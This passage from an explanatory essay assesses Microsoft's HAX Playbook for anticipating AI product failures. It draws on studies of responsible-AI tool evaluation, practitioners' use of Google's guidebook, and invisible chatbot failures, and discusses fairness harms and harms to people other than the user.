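After building the Playbook, Hong and colleagues evaluated it and concluded that it had the potential to encourage product teams to prioritise failure scenarios as well as ideal ones. They also saw potential for it to standardise how people describe AI failures, in terms of what the user experiences, and to act as a boundary object between user experience designers, data scientists and engineers. The 12 interviews took place before the tool was built and shaped its design, so they are evidence that practitioners needed help but not that the Playbook provides it.

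The first benefit addresses a problem with practitioners' prototypes, which often left failures out. The second matters because people in different professions record the same fault differently. For the recipe search, an engineer might log a rise in the word error rate, while a designer might note that people give up on the feature in the kitchen. A failure scenario gives them one description to discuss, in which the cook asks about eggs, gets chicken recipes and can't tell why.

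The researchers rightly call the three benefits "potential," because they concern what a team pays attention to and how its members talk to each other, rather than how often the finished product fails. A team could gain all three and still ship the product unchanged because the schedule left no time for fixes.

Weak evidence of this kind is normal in the field. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Most evaluations tested usability, or how easily people can use a tool, largely in small qualitative studies. Only four publications directly discussed claims about effectiveness, the extent to which using a tool causes the intended outcome.

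Two of Berman and colleagues' criticisms would matter to anyone testing the Playbook. Evaluators tended to observe one person alone with a tool, which can't show whether it helps several professions work together. Someone who finds a tool easy to use in a study may still not get a manager's support for spending time on it at work. They recommend learning from education and medicine, where researchers compare people who receive an intervention with people who don't. They accept that this is harder with AI teams, whose tools and working practices keep changing.

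A smaller test would still be worth running. Researchers could have some teams list likely failures with the Playbook and others without it, then compare the lists with the failures that appear after launch. If users met 20 distinct failures, a team that had listed 12 of them would have foreseen 60%, and a team that had listed 7 would have foreseen 35%. The researchers would also need to count the listed failures that never happened, or a team could score well by listing everything it could think of. The test would measure only how well teams foresee failures, but that is the Playbook's main purpose.

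### How practitioners use a similar resource

There is better evidence about the everyday use of Google's People + AI Guidebook, a collection of design advice, examples and workshop exercises. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 practitioners from 23 product teams at 14 organisations for *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*.

Their answers make the Playbook's second and third benefits more believable. Several practitioners said a shared language was a major benefit, and one explained that colleagues would use the same term for different things. Others cited the guidebook to win support for a design, since a published principle persuades a team more easily than one person's preference. A designer working on medical diagnosis had teammates separately write down the intended user, the intended use and the value to that user. Their answers differed, which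 gave the team specific disagreements to resolve.

Most participants in Yildirim and colleagues' study discovered problems with their products during testing or after launch, and several wanted to anticipate them earlier. One said that most of the team's learning came from internal testing of a live feature, when any change was expensive. This suggests demand for a tool like the Playbook. But the participants already had a guidebook with a chapter on errors and still found problems late, so guidance alone may not be enough. The Playbook might do better because its questions address a team's specific plan, but the study did not cover it.

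Participants' major criticism was that the guidebook gave them little help in finding the right problem to solve, though it did help them improve a design they already had. One data science team had to predict when a search would finish loading all its relevant results, but user research then showed that people cared only about the first three. Even an accurate list of the ways that prediction could fail might not have helped anyone.

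The Playbook has the same limitation, since its questions are about a system that is already planned. The recipe search team should find out whether cooks want to ask questions aloud before working out how the answers could go wrong.

The study's sample favours the guidebook. All 31 participants had already used it, and 16 worked at Google, which made it. The researchers couldn't recruit any engineers or data scientists, so the reports of better communication come only from designers, user researchers and product managers.

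### How often language models fail, and who notices

In July 2026, five years after the launch, Microsoft still described the Playbook as a preview for products such as conversational agents and text prediction. Conversational agents now include chatbots that write essays and debug code, and many of their failures differ from a misheard search.

Potts and Sudhof studied 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and detected some kind of failure in 63% of them. Only 12% of the conversations with failures had entirely visible ones, meaning that the user corrected the chatbot, complained or otherwise reacted. Another 9% had both visible and invisible failures. A company that relies on complaints would therefore miss most failures.

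The remaining 79% overstates how often people are fooled, because in most of the conversations the user sent only one message and had no later chance to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. That is still high, but it is a fairer estimate of how often people say nothing when they have the chance.

Language models sorted the conversations by first tagging each one with signals such as a factual error or a frustrated user, then classifying it from a short report of those tags. The researchers compared two models' classifications using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.84 when the models used the reports and 0.62 when they used the conversations. The higher figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because two models can agree on what a report implies even if the report is wrong.

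To estimate how newer models would do, Potts and Sudhof had four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the messages from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The original answers had failed 41.7% of the time, and the newer models failed less than 10%. Between the original answers and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, cases of drifting off topic fell from 74 to 0, and stalled conversations fell from 167 to 8. Cases of answering without asking for clarification fell only from 790 to 434, and cases of delivering more than the user wanted rose from 344 to 558.

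Those last two signals are shaky, since the models that tagged them agreed only slightly more often than chance. They are also warning signs, which can appear without a failure. Sonnet answered without clarifying in 21.7% of cases but failed in fewer than 10%, so most of those answers must have been acceptable.

The overall improvement is too large to dismiss, but "less than 10%" may be too low. Potts and Sudhof argue that their main results are reliable because the models doing the sorting were much stronger than the ones they judged. The sorting models didn't have that advantage here, and Opus 4.6 was judging its own answers. The researchers also report that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but that was largely guaranteed by the set-up, since no users were there to react to the new answers.

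Who uses the product matters too. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a language model rate users' skill with AI in about 21,000 conversations. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, against 24% for the least skilled, partly because they attempted harder tasks. But only 22.1% of the skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least skilled. As a share of all conversations, invisible failures therefore come to:

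- Most skilled: 64% × 22.1% ≈ 14%
- Least skilled: 24% × 85.6% ≈ 21%

The least skilled users had fewer failures overall but more that they didn't comment on. Some of this gap is circular, because the model rated people as skilled partly for questioning and refining answers, which also makes failures visible.

The finding is still useful for planning user tests. Colleagues who use chatbots all day will probably catch more errors than customers will, so the team should recruit some beginners. It should give them tasks with answers it can check and look at what they end up believing, because asking whether they were satisfied would miss people who were happy with a wrong answer.

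### Where the four failure types fit badly

A chatbot that takes typed messages doesn't need to detect an activation phrase or recognize speech, so it has few attention or perception failures. The understanding and response categories therefore have to cover almost all of its failures.

The "understanding" category still works well. A common failure in the ChatGPT conversations was the "silent mismatch", in which the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask. The assistant made the same mistake when it gave a whisky company's founding date to someone watching a fight.

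The theory of grounding behind the four types also holds up. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), an analysis of conversation logs, found that language models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification, and that early failures to establish mutual understanding predicted later breakdowns. It is therefore still good advice to design a chatbot to check what an ambiguous request means.

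The table compares five of Potts and Sudhof's kinds of invisible failure with the four types. The last column is a judgement based on their definitions.

| Failure | What happens | Fit with the four types |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mismatch | The chatbot plausibly answers a different question | Good: an understanding failure |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot gives a wrong answer with unwarranted certainty, and the user accepts it | Partial: a response failure, but the label says little about the cause |
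| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the user's goal | Poor: each reply may follow sensibly from the last |
| Death spiral | The chatbot keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections | Poor: the problem is the repetition |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier statement without admitting it | Poor: it takes two replies to see the fault |

Fluent false answers are the most serious problem for the Playbook. A team can classify them as response failures, but that category also covers outdated facts, such as the wrong closing time for Taco Bell, and an outdated fact needs a different fix from an invented reference. More importantly, users can recover only from errors they notice, and a cook who reads that hard-boiled eggs take four minutes sees no sign of a mistake. The design has to give people a reason to check, for instance by showing where the answer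 came from, or the system has to check the answer itself.

Mistakes that carry through several steps cause a different difficulty. Suppose a cook asks a chatbot to scale a recipe from four people to ten, write a shopping list and order the food. The chatbot doubles the recipe instead of multiplying it by 2.5, so the recipe calls for eight eggs instead of ten. The list and the order both follow correctly from the wrong recipe. A team that reviewed each step separately would find no fault in the last two, although the cook discovers the problem only when the food arrives. Looking for the earliest mistake still leads to the scaling error, but the team has to examine the whole task. Its failure scenario also has to describe the eventual result, which is that the cook is two eggs short.

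### Adding the missing failures

Microsoft invites teams to extend the Playbook to other AI scenarios, which is a reasonable answer to much of the criticism. A team could add a question about whether users will have long conversations with the product. Teams that answer yes would get a task such as "Correct the chatbot twice and see whether its answer changes", which would expose a death spiral before launch. Teams could take most of the remaining text from the published definitions of the other failures.

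Practitioners also seem willing to do this kind of work. In the guidebook study, 11 of the 23 teams had made their own design resources. One designer told Yildirim and colleagues that however good such tools became, the team would still have to choose what was relevant to its field. But several participants said it was hard to make others in their organisations aware of the internal resources. A team that improves its copy of the Playbook could have the same trouble.

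Extending the Playbook also has a limit, because a team can only add failures it already knows about. Much of the Playbook's value lies in helping people discover failures they haven't thought of, but someone who opens Microsoft's copy for the first time sees only the failures Microsoft has included. If the team building the recipe chatbot has never heard of a death spiral, it won't know to add that failure to the file.

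### When other methods are better

Moore et al. built fAIlureNotes to help designers explore where a computer vision model fails. They describe the Playbook as a low-cost tool for use early in the process, but note that it doesn't let a team work with a specific model. The two tools are therefore useful at different times, as are the guidebook and a review of real conversations.

| Method | When to use it | What it needs | What it can find |
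|---|---|---|---|
| HAX Playbook | Before building the system | A product plan and people from several professions | Failures common to that kind of product |
| People + AI Guidebook | While defining and designing the product | Time to read the advice and adapt it | Gaps in the design, such as missing explanations or controls |
| fAIlureNotes | Once a computer vision model exists | The model itself | Failures of that particular model |
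| Conversation review, as in Potts and Sudhof | After people start using the product | Conversation records and capable language models to sort them | Failures that users didn't report |

The Playbook's top place in the table is less of an advantage than it was in 2021, because a team that builds on an existing language model can try the model on the first day. The team may learn more about the model from an hour of testing it with real customers' questions than from any prepared list. The Playbook's list is still useful for deciding what to try, because people testing a chatbot tend to ask it sensible questions one at a time and may not think to contradict it, change the subject or return to something it said ten messages earlier.

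### Harms that users don't experience

The Playbook can support responsible AI work by getting a team to plan for people who receive a wrong or useless result. It helps less when the failure harms some people more than others, or harms someone other than the person who receives the result.

Suppose the recipe search garbles 5% of queries. That average could consist of a 2% error rate for four-fifths of its users and a 17% rate for the remaining fifth, who have an accent the recogniser handles badly:

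0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%

"Transcription error" would appear once on the team's list in either case. To find the unfairness, the team has to measure errors separately for different groups. It may need help from other sources, since Yildirim and colleagues found that practitioners lacked the vocabulary to describe fairness problems and needed more detail than industry guidelines gave them.

The person harmed may not be a user. If a chatbot that summarises job applications for recruiters leaves out an applicant's main qualification, the recruiter may read a clear, well-written summary and reject the applicant. In a scenario about the user's experience, this would count as a success, because the recruiter got a quick answer and noticed nothing wrong. The applicant did not use the system and has no way to correct the error.

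Some harms don't involve a failure in the Playbook's sense. A writing assistant that helps a fraudster compose convincing messages has done what its user wanted. Finding and fixing ways the assistant might misunderstand the fraudster would make the problem worse.

A team therefore needs to ask separately who else the product affects and how someone could misuse it. Berman and colleagues describe responsible AI tools that aim to bring affected people's views into development. The application summariser's team would need those views even if every recruiter were satisfied. The team could show applicants the summaries of their own applications, ask what was missing, and add those omissions to its list of failures.
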